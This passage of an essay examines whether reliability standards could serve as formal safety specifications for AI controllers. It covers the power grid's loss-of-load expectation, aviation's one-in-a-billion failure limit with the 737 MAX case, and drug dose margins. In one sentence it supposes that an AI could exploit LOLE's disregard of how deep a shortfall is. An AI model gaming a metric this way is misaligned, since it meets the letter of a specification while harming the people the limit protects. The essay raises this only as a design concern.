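The method turns these limits into penalties. It simulates a day, adds up the cost of electricity and the size of every breach, and adjusts the neural networks to reduce the total. After several rounds, it raises the penalty for any limit the networks still breach and repeats the process. Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

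On a test day outside the networks' training data, the worst voltage breach was 0.0362 of the nominal voltage without voltage penalties and 0.0095 with them. With the penalties, the highest voltage was 1.0595 times the nominal voltage, against a limit of 1.05. The penalties raised the cost of running the homes that day from $4,452 to $4,724. Over 31 test days, GradMAP cost less than every rival method and had some of the smallest breaches.

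That is good performance for a learned controller, but a verifier checking the voltage limit would reject the controller because of that one day. Zhou and colleagues don't set a permitted probability of a breach, attempt a proof, or use LOLE in the specification. LOLE would be of little use there because the neural networks control how flexible devices respond, not how much capacity the country builds.

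In its 2024 call for applications, ARIA suggested tasks on both timescales, including real-time dispatch and grid stabilisation as well as long-term planning of transmission capacity, where a standard like LOLE would fit more naturally. The most ambitious goal was to have an operator using such a system by 2028. ARIA cancelled the second round but let the first-round projects finish. No SAGEflex output so far includes a proof that a controller meets a grid reliability standard.

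### Where one day in ten years came from

An engineer who used LOLE in a specification would adopt a number that became standard through repetition. Billinton and Chu (2015) traced how the loss-of-load probability went from an idea to an accepted standard in *Early Evolution of LOLP*. Their slides, *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, go through the early papers one by one and record whether each justified its number.

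The story starts at a conference of American electrical engineers in Chicago in 1947. Four papers proposed using probability theory to decide how much spare capacity a utility needs, and none of them set a standard:

- Calabrese worked through examples with daily shortfall probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which correspond to one day in about 3, 27 and 270 years.
- Lyman calculated the size of outages and did not use a loss-of-load probability.
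- Seelye suggested that a shortage once in 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable.
- Loane and Watchorn considered anything from one day in 27 years to one day in 88 years acceptable, and implied that one day in 8.66 years might be undesirable.

All of them wrote that the right level depended on personal judgement and local conditions. Some of the figures may also have been chosen partly because they are regular steps on a logarithmic scale. One day in 27 years is a probability of 10^−4 per day, and one day in 8.66 years is 10^−3.5.

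By 1950 Watchorn had changed position and recommended one day in 8 to 10 years. His worked example used 8.66 years, which had looked undesirable three years earlier. In a discussion of another paper that year, he called one day in ten years "both reasonable and adequate" and cited three of his own papers. Billinton and Chu checked them and found the recommendation but no explanation of how he had arrived at it. A 1951 paper by Watchorn again presented the figure as a belief, provided the calculation included every factor that affects the need for capacity.

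Other engineers were still using different numbers. Calabrese considered one day in 50 years satisfactory, after allowing for voltage reductions. Steinberg used one day in 7 years, which he and a co-author later attributed to judgement and to the practice of other companies. Stranrud used one day in 14.6 years as an example and said that each utility should weigh the cost of reserves against the consequences of cutting customers off. In 1957 Kirchmayer and colleagues adopted one day in ten years for a planning study, but called for a better standard that would balance the two costs. Watchorn replied that one day in ten years was already close to the economic optimum, and again gave no calculation.

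By 1960 most papers used a limit of one day in ten years. That year a committee of the engineers' institute published a comparison of the main methods. It did not recommend a limit, and wrote that choosing one required "the exercise of informed judgement". Watchorn, commenting on the report, described 0.1 days per year as generally accepted, but added that the possible savings might justify breaking with the tradition. By 1964 he cited the figure without qualification.

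The engineers did not even count the same days. Limmer's 1958 paper applied the standard of one day in ten years to the 253 weekdays in a year. If only those days count, the small grid has an LOLE of 0.075 and passes the standard it failed before.

PJM's members approved the criterion in the early 1970s. Rocha Garrido reports that it was derived mainly on numerical grounds, probably because computers were limited at the time, and that PJM "is not aware of any study" justifying it by the costs and benefits of avoiding unserved energy. The IEEE working group, many of whose members use the standard in their work, calls it arbitrary.

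The number may be right even though its origin is arbitrary. Utilities have planned around it for over half a century, and an operator that abandoned it would need a reason. But the argument for adopting it because it was a considered public decision is weak. The 1947 authors left the choice to each utility's judgement, and later authors mostly repeated a colleague's figure. Billinton and Chu's account of how engineers chose it doesn't mention consumers, who paid for the extra capacity and lived with the blackouts.

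### Britain's three hours

Britain derived its limit from a cost-benefit calculation. Extra capacity costs money every year but reduces unserved energy, so the cheapest level for society minimises this total:

(cost of capacity) × (capacity built) + (value of lost load) × EUE

The value of lost load is the amount that consumers would lose, in money, for each unit of electricity they wanted and did not get. One more megawatt of capacity saves one megawatt-hour in every hour of shortfall. Its yearly benefit is therefore LOLE, measured in hours, times the value of lost load. Building more is worthwhile until that benefit falls to the cost of the last megawatt, which gives:

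LOLE = cost of new capacity / value of lost load

In 2013 Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change put the cost of a new gas-fired peaking plant at about £47,000 per megawatt per year, and the value of lost load at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.8 hours per year, which the department rounded to 3.

By the British standard, the small grid has too much capacity, even though it fails the American one. Another megawatt would cost £47,000 a year and save only 0.442 MWh, worth about £7,500. PJM's 0.358 hours per year would be optimal at the British cost of capacity only if lost load were worth about £131,000 per megawatt-hour, nearly eight times the British figure. The comparison is rough because American costs differ, but it suggests that the standard of one day in ten years implies a high value for avoiding a shortage.

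The £17,000 came from surveys that the consultancy London Economics carried out for the government and the energy regulator, Ofgem. The surveys asked households and small and medium-sized businesses about short power cuts, including what payment they would accept in return for having one. The figure is a weighted average for those two groups at peak times on winter weekdays, and it excludes large industrial users. Dividing by £10,000 instead would have given 4.7 hours, and dividing by £35,000 would have given 1.3 hours.

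The average therefore depends on some value judgements. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it, so asking what payment they would accept leads to a stricter standard. Weighting the answers by electricity use gives large consumers more influence. The value people place on avoiding short power cuts is also of little use for valuing a three-day cut, in which food spoils and homes become dangerously cold. Anyone can find these choices in the method and dispute them, which is hard to do with a number that Watchorn merely believed to be reasonable.

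The European Union's energy regulators adopted the same general approach in 2020. Stephen and colleagues note that it treats LOLE loosely as the share of time in shortfall, although an hour with ten minutes of shortfall counts as a full hour. They also point out that Britain calculates LOLE in half-hour steps, so a limit of 3 hours could mean either three hours that each contain a shortfall or six half-hours that each contain one. They expect the difference to be fairly small when shortages last more than an hour, but a formal specification would have to define which is meant.

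Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, did a similar study using outage costs from customer surveys. According to Billinton and Chu, it compared plans with reserves from 18 to 38 percent and found that the total cost barely changed over a range of reliability levels. The planners had to use judgement to pick a level within that range, and they chose the more reliable end because a little too much capacity costs less than too little and the model left some risks out.

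### What LOLE does not count

LOLE does not measure the depth of a shortfall, so shortages of 1 MW and 10,000 MW each count as one day or one hour. An AI minimising some other quantity could exploit this. powerquality.blog's *Part 4 Loss of Load Probability* (2021) makes the same criticism of the related probability measure, which cannot distinguish one large shortfall from several small ones. EUE includes depth, but it treats 1,000 homes without power for an hour the same as 100 similar homes without power for ten hours.

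Neither measure shows who loses power. When two of the small grid's generators fail, the operator must cut 80 of the 180 MW, and LOLE is the same whether the cuts rotate among all the neighbourhoods or always fall on one. The harm also depends on what people were using the electricity for. A home with a medical ventilator and one with a heated swimming pool may draw the same power, and cutting off either for an hour would then add the same amount to EUE.

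The usual calculation also covers only shortages of generating capacity. It compares total supply with total demand and leaves out most failures in the network that connects them. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power, even though Spain had plenty of generation and was exporting electricity to its neighbours. The expert panel that investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to excessive voltage. Protection systems disconnected generators, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect, in a cascade that took seconds.

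An LOLE study would have classed that hour as safe, because available supply exceeded demand until the cascade began. Many of Spain's solar and wind plants were operating under rules that did not have them adjust to voltage changes. Much of the equipment therefore met its requirements, like the vent that released gas over the school. An AI proven to meet Britain's or PJM's limit could have run the Spanish grid that day with no obligation to prevent the blackout.

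Voltage limits like those in GradMAP come closer to describing this hazard, but a limit on normal operation isn't enough. The specification would also need a world model of when generators disconnect themselves and how each disconnection changes the voltage elsewhere.

### Recent revisions

Texas changed its reliability standard after a failure that LOLE describes poorly. During a winter storm in February 2021, the grid operator ordered power cuts that lasted almost three days and reached 20,000 MW. Operators could not rotate cuts of that size among neighbourhoods, so many homes stayed dark and cold throughout. Under a standard of one day in ten years, the cuts used up about thirty years' allowance if counted in days, but only ten years' if counted as one event, which is another common reading of the standard.

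In 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a standard with three limits:

- Frequency: on average, no more than one loss-of-load event in ten years.
- Duration: an event should last less than 12 hours.
- Magnitude: the cuts in any hour should be smaller than the amount that operators can safely rotate among customers.

The second and third limits allow a small probability of exceeding them, so a formal specification would express them as bounds on probability, alongside a bound on the expected number of events. The limit on magnitude partly addresses who loses power, because when operators can rotate the cuts, the same households do not go without electricity for days. Texas kept the old frequency limit of one event in ten years and added the other two limits to it.

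Other revisions measure unserved energy, which is the demand that supply fails to meet. *Evolving planning criteria for a sustainable power grid* (2026) calls methods based on the one-day-in-ten-years standard insufficient for grids with more variable supply and rising demand. It describes risk bands that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the continent's grids, recommends for unserved energy. Risk is low if unserved energy is zero or close to it, medium up to 0.002 percent of annual demand, and high above that.

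The upper boundary equals Australia's limit and is much looser than one day in ten years for a grid like PJM's. PJM delivers roughly 800 million MWh a year, so 1,007 MWh is about 0.00013 percent of the total, and unserved energy could grow sixteenfold before PJM entered the high-risk band. A measure that captures more of the harm can therefore have a looser threshold. ESIG's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), a report from an association of grid engineers, treats the choice of threshold as an economic trade-off and discusses the difficulties of setting it using the value of lost load and the cost of new capacity.

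Demand from data centres has led to a dispute about whose demand a reliability standard should protect. In December 2025 PJM's auction for future capacity fell about 6,600 MW short of its reliability requirement, and PJM attributed most of the growth in demand to data centres. Earlier that year it had proposed connecting some new data centres without securing capacity for them, and technology companies objected. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator have large new users disconnected during an emergency.

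In the small grid, the definition of D alone can change LOLE about a hundredfold. A data centre that uses 30 MW around the clock would raise the evening peak to 210 MW, so that a single outage would cause a shortfall, and LOLE would rise from 0.109 to 10.8 days per year. If the data centre must switch off during shortages and the regulator stops counting its demand, LOLE returns to 0.109, even though nobody has built a generator or improved the controller. A regulator has to decide how to define D before anyone can write the specification.

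## Aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure appears in the guidance on 14 CFR 25.1309, an American regulation covering the systems and equipment of large passenger and cargo aircraft. European regulators use the same number. Unlike LOLE, which counts every shortfall alike, the aviation standard grades harms by severity and sets stricter limits for worse ones. It also includes requirements that are not probabilities, and the number is meant to be used together with them.

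### Severity classes and their limits

The regulation applies to failure conditions, which are states that affect the aircraft or people and result from one or more failures or errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised the regulation in August 2024. The final rule, FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), expresses the limits in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document issued three days later, gives the numerical limits.

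| Class | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
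| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA describes each of these limits as "on the order of" the stated figure, because data on component failures are imprecise. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it may accept a result up to three times the limit, and occasionally more. A system with a calculated rate of 3 in a billion could therefore comply, although a verifier with a threshold of 1 in a billion would reject it.

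The boundary between the two worst classes is also vague. The guidance defines multiple deaths as two or more, so a "small number" of deaths ought to mean one. A note in the FAA's proposal defined it that way, but Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. The FAA dropped the note and wrote that it would continue to accept the existing practice, in which manufacturers interpret the term according to aircraft size, number of occupants and fleet size. An engineer writing a formal specification has to set the boundary at a specific number of deaths, and moving an outcome from one class to the other changes its probability limit by a factor of 100.

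The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The designer has to assume that any component can fail on any flight. Several failures count as one if the designer cannot show that they are independent, as when two computers lose power through the same cable. The FAA allows an exception if every knowledgeable person would conclude that the failure would not happen, but it forbids using probabilities to make that case.

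The 2024 rule adds limits on latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. Suppose a backup pump has failed unnoticed and the loss of the main pump would now be catastrophic. Averaged over the fleet, losing both pumps might be rare enough to pass, but every flight with the dead backup is far more dangerous than that average. For such a pair of failures, if the designer cannot practically add more protection, the probability that the latent failure is present must be at most 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. These limits apply in addition to the average of 1 in a billion.

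### What "per flight hour" means

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the failure condition is predicted to occur during the operating lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total number of hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, an engineer works out the average flight, calculates the probability of the failure condition on that flight, and divides by the flight's length in hours. If a fault can persist from one flight to the next, the engineer averages the probability over a series of flights before dividing.

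The exposure unit causes difficulty when a system works for only part of a flight. Suppose a neural network lands an aircraft whose average flight lasts eight hours, and the landing takes three minutes. The same limit of 1 in a billion per hour then allows very different probabilities of failure per landing:

| How the engineer counts exposure | Highest probability of failure per landing |
|---|---|
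| The whole eight-hour flight | 8 in 1 billion |
| One hour per flight | 1 in 1 billion |
| The three minutes of the landing | 1 in 20 billion |

The current guidance uses one hour per flight for functions like this and rules out spreading the risk over the whole flight. The version it replaced, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), based the limit on the operation's actual duration, which, read literally, gives the strictest figure in the table. The permitted probability per landing therefore rose by a factor of 20, but the limit stayed at 1 in a billion, so anyone who copied only the limit would not know which version they had adopted.

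### Where one in a billion came from

The British aviation authority worked out the basis of the figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Its engineers could not assess such complex and interdependent systems with the older prescriptive rules, which specified details such as guards for chain sprockets. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the former association of European aviation authorities, sets out the reasoning, and the FAA's 2024 guidance gives much the same account:

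1. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Problems with the aircraft's systems caused about 10 percent of them, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should not have a higher rate of such accidents than that.
4. An aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely.
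5. Each of these conditions gets an equal share of the total, which is one per billion hours.

In symbols, the limit for each condition is:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Steps 1 and 2 are loosely based on data. According to the FAA, the British authority "roughly estimated" the 10 percent. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. At that rate, systems caused four accidents per 10 million hours, so the target of one was a fourfold improvement. If regulators had only required new aircraft to be no worse than that record, they would have allowed each failure condition 4 in a billion per hour.

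Step 3 is a value judgement. The JAA considered it "reasonable" that new aircraft should have no more system-related accidents than existing ones. Accident records can show how often aircraft crashed, but not whether that was too often or how much passengers would have paid for safer aircraft. Unlike Britain's three-hour standard for electricity, the aviation standard was derived without the cost of making aircraft safer or a value for the lives lost.

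Steps 4 and 5 are conventions. The British authority had found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft, and nobody could tell whether the total was acceptable until they had analysed every system. Assuming 100 conditions and dividing the acceptable total equally among them let engineers assess each system separately. The JAA acknowledged that it assumed the number of conditions "arbitrarily".

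The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions matters more as aircraft acquire new functions. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each would need a limit of 1 in 10 billion per flight hour to keep the original total. If regulators kept the limit at 1 in a billion, the total could reach one accident per million hours. Systems alone would then be allowed the same rate of serious accidents as all causes combined in the historical record used to derive the limit. A manufacturer that adds a learned function with five new catastrophic failure conditions doesn't have to tighten the limits on the existing hundred.

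The size of the fleet also changes what the number permits. Suppose each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life and every condition is exactly at its limit:

| Fleet | Total hours | Expected occurrences of one condition | Expected occurrences of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 aircraft | 30 million | 0.03 | 3 |
| 10,000 aircraft | 600 million | 0.6 | 60 |

In the small fleet, a given condition has about a 3 percent chance of ever occurring, which fits the regulation's wording that nobody expects it to happen. In the large fleet, the chance is about 45 percent, and keeping it at 3 percent would require a limit of 1 in 20 billion flight hours. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore fits the wording for a moderately sized fleet but not for a very large one. An AI controller installed in many types of aircraft at once could accumulate flight hours faster than any single type.

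Regulators have nonetheless kept the number and extended its use. The FAA adopted the British approach in guidance issued in 1982. Vincent reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same limit to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The FAA defends the values on the grounds that aircraft designed under this guidance have turned out to be acceptably safe. That is better evidence than the original derivation, but it supports the whole package of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical limits rather than the number alone. The FAA adds that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", so an AI developer who used 1 in a billion as society's accepted rate of air disasters would be giving it a meaning the FAA rejects.

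### The rule as a formal specification

Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The network reads angle-of-attack sensors, which measure that angle, and lowers the nose when it predicts a stall. If it lowers the nose at the wrong time, the aircraft may hit the ground.

Let h be true in every state where the network has made it impossible to continue the flight and land safely, and let T be the length of the average flight, here 2.5 hours. The main requirements for this catastrophic failure condition are:

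- Average probability: P[ F≤T h ] / T ≤ 10⁻⁹
- No single failure: P_f[ F≤T h ] = 0 for every single failure f

P_f is the probability in a version of the world model where f is the only failure. Both requirements must hold, so a very low average cannot compensate for a single failure that leads to disaster. If the combination includes a latent failure, the limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 become further clauses. The whole specification is a conjunction, and ψ could be 1 if the system meets every clause and 0 otherwise.

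Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a steep angle once in 100,000 hours. If the network relies on one sensor, it breaks the ban on single failures, and its failure rate is 10,000 times the limit. If it lowers the nose only when two independent sensors agree, both must fail on the same flight. For a 2.5-hour flight, the probability is (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)², or 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That uses a quarter of the allowance and leaves the rest for everything else that could cause the same condition, including the network. But if one sensor failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, the rate rises to about 1 in 100 million per hour. The design then exceeds the limit tenfold and also breaks the ban, because the two failures are not independent.

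The network's own mistakes are harder to classify. The FAA distinguishes a failure, after which a component no longer works as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the design. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. If the sensors work and the network still misjudges the situation, an assessor could treat the wrong command as a malfunction of one component. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would then apply, so the network would have to be incapable of causing one by itself. The assessor could instead treat the misjudgement as a design error, which the manufacturer would have to control through a rigorous development process.

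Neither approach limits the network to one mistake in a billion hours. The FAA provides its numbers only for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, mainly parts that fail at random with a measurable frequency. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA explained that its methods did not directly apply to software because nobody could assess how many errors remained after development and testing. Using the billion-hour limit as a neural network's permitted error rate is therefore new, even in aviation.

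The standard does help with the world model. An appendix to the 2024 guidance lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification for weather and operating conditions, including strong crosswinds, cargo fires and rejected take-offs. A modeller would otherwise have to estimate and defend these figures, but some remain uncertain. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, the FAA lists both 1 in 100 flights, from observations in service, and 4 in a million flights, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

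The choice between them largely determines how good the network has to be. Suppose that failing to act in such conditions would be catastrophic, and let q be the probability that the network fails to act when needed. The limit per flight is 2.5 in a billion, so:

- With the observed frequency, 0.01 × q ≤ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the network may miss 1 case in 4 million.
- With the study's frequency, 0.000004 × q ≤ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and it may miss 1 case in 1,600.

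A network that misses the standard by a factor of 2,000 under the first assumption can meet it under the second. The multiplication is also valid only if the network's probability of error in these conditions is no higher than q. If q comes from tests in ordinary flight, it may be much too low, since a learned function tends to be least reliable in rare situations that its training data barely covered.

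### What researchers have proved about aviation networks

Most proofs about neural networks in aviation concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It advises an aircraft to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to continue as it is. Its designers calculate the advice in advance and store it in a large table. To save memory, researchers compressed an early version of the table from about two gigabytes into 45 neural networks totalling a few megabytes. The networks only approximate the table, so their advice may differ from it.

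In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an algorithm that could prove statements about these networks. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, and each neuron either passes on a signal or outputs zero. For any given combination of active and inactive neurons, the network is a set of linear equations, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues examined ten properties. Reluplex proved one of them, that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, for every input in a specified range. It found inputs that violated some of the others.

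Such proofs have become much faster. An annual competition for neural-network verifiers uses the ACAS Xu networks as a standard benchmark, with 186 network-property pairs, and the leading tools can settle each pair within about two minutes. But the properties describe individual pieces of advice, so proving them does not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move.

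Bak and Tran (2022) examined that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found starting positions from which the aircraft would collide. Individual proofs about the networks' advice had not ruled out these collisions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer studied a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. They proved that the aircraft would stay safe over an unlimited period in some scenarios, and mapped the regions where the networks were unsafe in others.

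These results resemble the ban on single failures more than the billion-hour limit, because they show that a bad outcome cannot happen under stated conditions. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues came closer to the numerical limit in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They used a verifier to find all the advice a network might give in each small region of possible situations. They then assumed that the network always gave the worst of that advice, and calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near collision, given a model of the aircraft's random movements. The networks were only loosely based on the real collision-avoidance system.

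A bound of this kind applies to an encounter that has already begun, so converting it to a rate per flight hour requires knowing how often encounters occur. If a drone meets another aircraft on a collision course once in 10,000 hours, the system can fail in at most 1 in 100,000 such encounters and still meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours. Designers of collision-avoidance systems more often use a risk ratio, which divides the probability of a near collision with the system by the probability without it. A limit on this ratio is closer to a limit on added risk than to an absolute limit.

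Work on vision has produced statistical guarantees instead of proofs about every input. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou et al., 2025) studies networks that locate a runway in camera images. Its method enlarges the predicted box around the runway so that it should contain the true box with a probability the user chooses. The guarantee depends on new images resembling those used for calibration. Stricter guarantees also need more calibration images, and the standard version of the method would need about a billion to support a miss rate of 1 in a billion. None of these projects bounds the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour for a complete aircraft function.

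### What the standard leaves out

In calculating the failure rate, the FAA counts outside events such as lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". Separate aviation standards deal with security. A specification that inherited only 25.1309 would therefore count a crash caused by a sensor that ice had blocked, but not one caused by a sensor that an attacker had manipulated, even if the neural network received the same reading in both cases.

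Escape slides and emergency lighting are exempt because their importance depends on how an evacuation unfolds, and so many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA considers its probability impossible to determine. The FAA therefore requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead of a failure rate. Jammed flight controls, certain brake failures, engine parts that break through their casing and debris from propellers are also exempt from 25.1309, but separate rules cover them. An AI developer who copied the limit without the other rules would lose the protection those rules provide.

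The handling of evacuations is a useful precedent. The regulator had no credible way to calculate a probability, so it changed the type of requirement rather than inventing a number so that every harm could share the same limit. A formal specification could do the same by requiring an AI to leave certain equipment alone or to hand over control in certain situations.

The standard also covers more people than it used to. In 1988 the FAA defined failure conditions by their effects on the aircraft and its occupants. The 2024 definition adds other people, and the guidance mentions mechanics who could get an electric shock and ground crew who could be injured by a moving door. The catastrophic limit remained 1 in a billion flight hours, so the same allowance now has to include harm to these people.

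Human error is the most important omission from the calculation for AI. The FAA wrote in 1988 that calculating the probability of crew errors was not feasible, and the 2024 guidance repeats this. If a task is reasonable and the crew has enough information and time, the manufacturer may assume the crew will do it correctly. Engineers must consider foreseeable errors, but they don't include error rates in the calculation.

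Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes unless the pilot intervenes. If pilots fail to intervene in 1 case in 100, the crash rate is 1 in 10 million hours, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. If the manufacturer can assume that pilots always intervene, the system's calculated contribution to the crash rate is zero. An analysis based on that assumption doesn't provide a tolerable failure rate for an AI that takes over the pilot's role.

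### The Boeing 737 MAX

The assumption about pilots had fatal consequences on the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a false angle-of-attack reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

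The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the safety assessment in September 2019. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it. Boeing's engineers tested this assumption in a simulator, but they simulated only the movement of the aircraft, not the other effects of a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, those effects included a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of these at once.

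The classification determined which requirements applied. If a sensor gave a false reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure), a design that relied on it would fare as follows:

| Class of the failure condition | Against the numerical limit | Ban on single failures |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Meets it | Does not apply |
| Hazardous | Exceeds it 100 times | Does not apply |
| Catastrophic | Exceeds it 10,000 times | Forbids the design |

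The sensor and the software are the same in every row. In October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, although those assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. Given those assumptions and an incomplete review of the other effects in the cockpit, relying on a single sensor had met all the certification requirements. A verifier given the requirements for a major failure condition would also have passed the design.

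Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the crashes. According to a 2020 US House committee report, the company assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots took more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 such accidents could occur over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash.

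In November 2020 the FAA approved the MAX to fly again with changes to MCAS. The software now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the aircraft approaches a stall, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes removed the single point of failure and made the aircraft less dependent on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly.

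The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA cites the act as one reason for its 2024 guidance, which puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers that rely on a pilot's response should now verify that the warning will appear and that pilots will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and examine what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA also warns against using crew action as a substitute for proper system design.

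The revised regulation was not mainly a response to the MAX crashes. Advisory groups had recommended much of it by 2010, and the four NTSB recommendations that the FAA lists as addressed all predate the crashes. The revision puts the ban on single failures that cause catastrophic conditions into the text of 25.1309, and requires systems to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time to act. But the ban still applies only if someone has first classed the failure condition as catastrophic.

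Pilots' response times would enter a formal specification through the world model. If the modelled pilot always corrects an unwanted movement within four seconds, a verifier may find h unreachable. If the pilot sometimes takes ten seconds, the same controller may fail. A cautious modeller could include every response time observed in realistic tests and require the aircraft to survive all of them. Calculating an average crash rate would also require the probability of each response time, which the FAA still does not consider feasible to assess.

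## Medicine: dose margins, accuracy limits and accepted miss rates

Medical regulators and professional bodies use several kinds of margin, and each would give an AI a different specification. Medicine has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

| Kind of margin | Example | What the specification would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dose margin | The first human dose is at most a tenth of the dose that animal tests suggest is safe | The dose |
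| Accuracy limit | A low glucose reading is usually within 15 units of the true value | The error in a measurement |
| Accepted miss rate | Fewer than 1 percent of chest-pain patients sent home have a serious cardiac event within 30 days | How often patients come to harm |

Only the miss rate measures harm to patients. Dose margins and accuracy limits apply to something that happens before any harm occurs, so a developer who borrows one also needs a reason to think that staying within it keeps patients safe.

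### Dose margins

The developer of a new drug has to choose the first human dose mainly from animal data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the usual method in *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005). The method starts from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which FDA training slides define as the highest dose tested in an animal species that does not significantly increase adverse effects compared with a control group.

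Suppose the NOAEL is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats and 10 in dogs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each dose to a human equivalent. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so the FDA scales by body surface area, which means dividing the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8. The results are 8.1 and 5.6 mg/kg.
2. Take the figure from the most sensitive species, here 5.6 mg/kg from the dogs.
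3. Divide by a safety factor of 10, which gives 0.56 mg/kg.
4. Multiply by body weight. A volunteer who weighs 60 kg can start with about 33 mg.

The FDA justifies having a margin by pointing to what animal tests can miss. People may be more sensitive than animals, may absorb or break down the drug differently, and may have effects, such as headaches, that animals cannot report. These reasons do not explain the choice of a factor of ten, which the FDA describes as historically accepted. It advises a larger factor in some cases, such as when the drug's toxic effects are irreversible or hard to notice early.

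Food regulators use an older and larger factor. In 1954 two FDA toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed dividing the dose that caused no harm in animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for a food additive. If the dogs' 10 mg/kg were a daily dose of an additive, a 60 kg person could consume 6 mg a day, less than a fifth of the first drug dose. The drug limit protects healthy volunteers under medical observation, while the additive limit has to protect children and sick people who may eat the additive every day for life.

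Dourson and Stara (1983) collected the reasons toxicologists had given for the hundredfold factor. These varied by author and included differences in sensitivity between people, the small number of animals in a test, the difficulty of estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that chemicals in food reinforce one another. Later writers explained the 100 as ten for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by ten for differences among humans. The encyclopedia article *Safety Factors* reports that this explanation is now common, and that regulators sometimes use factors of 1,000 or even 5,000.

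*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* gives a version of the formula with a separate divisor for each kind of uncertainty:

RfD = NOAEL / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

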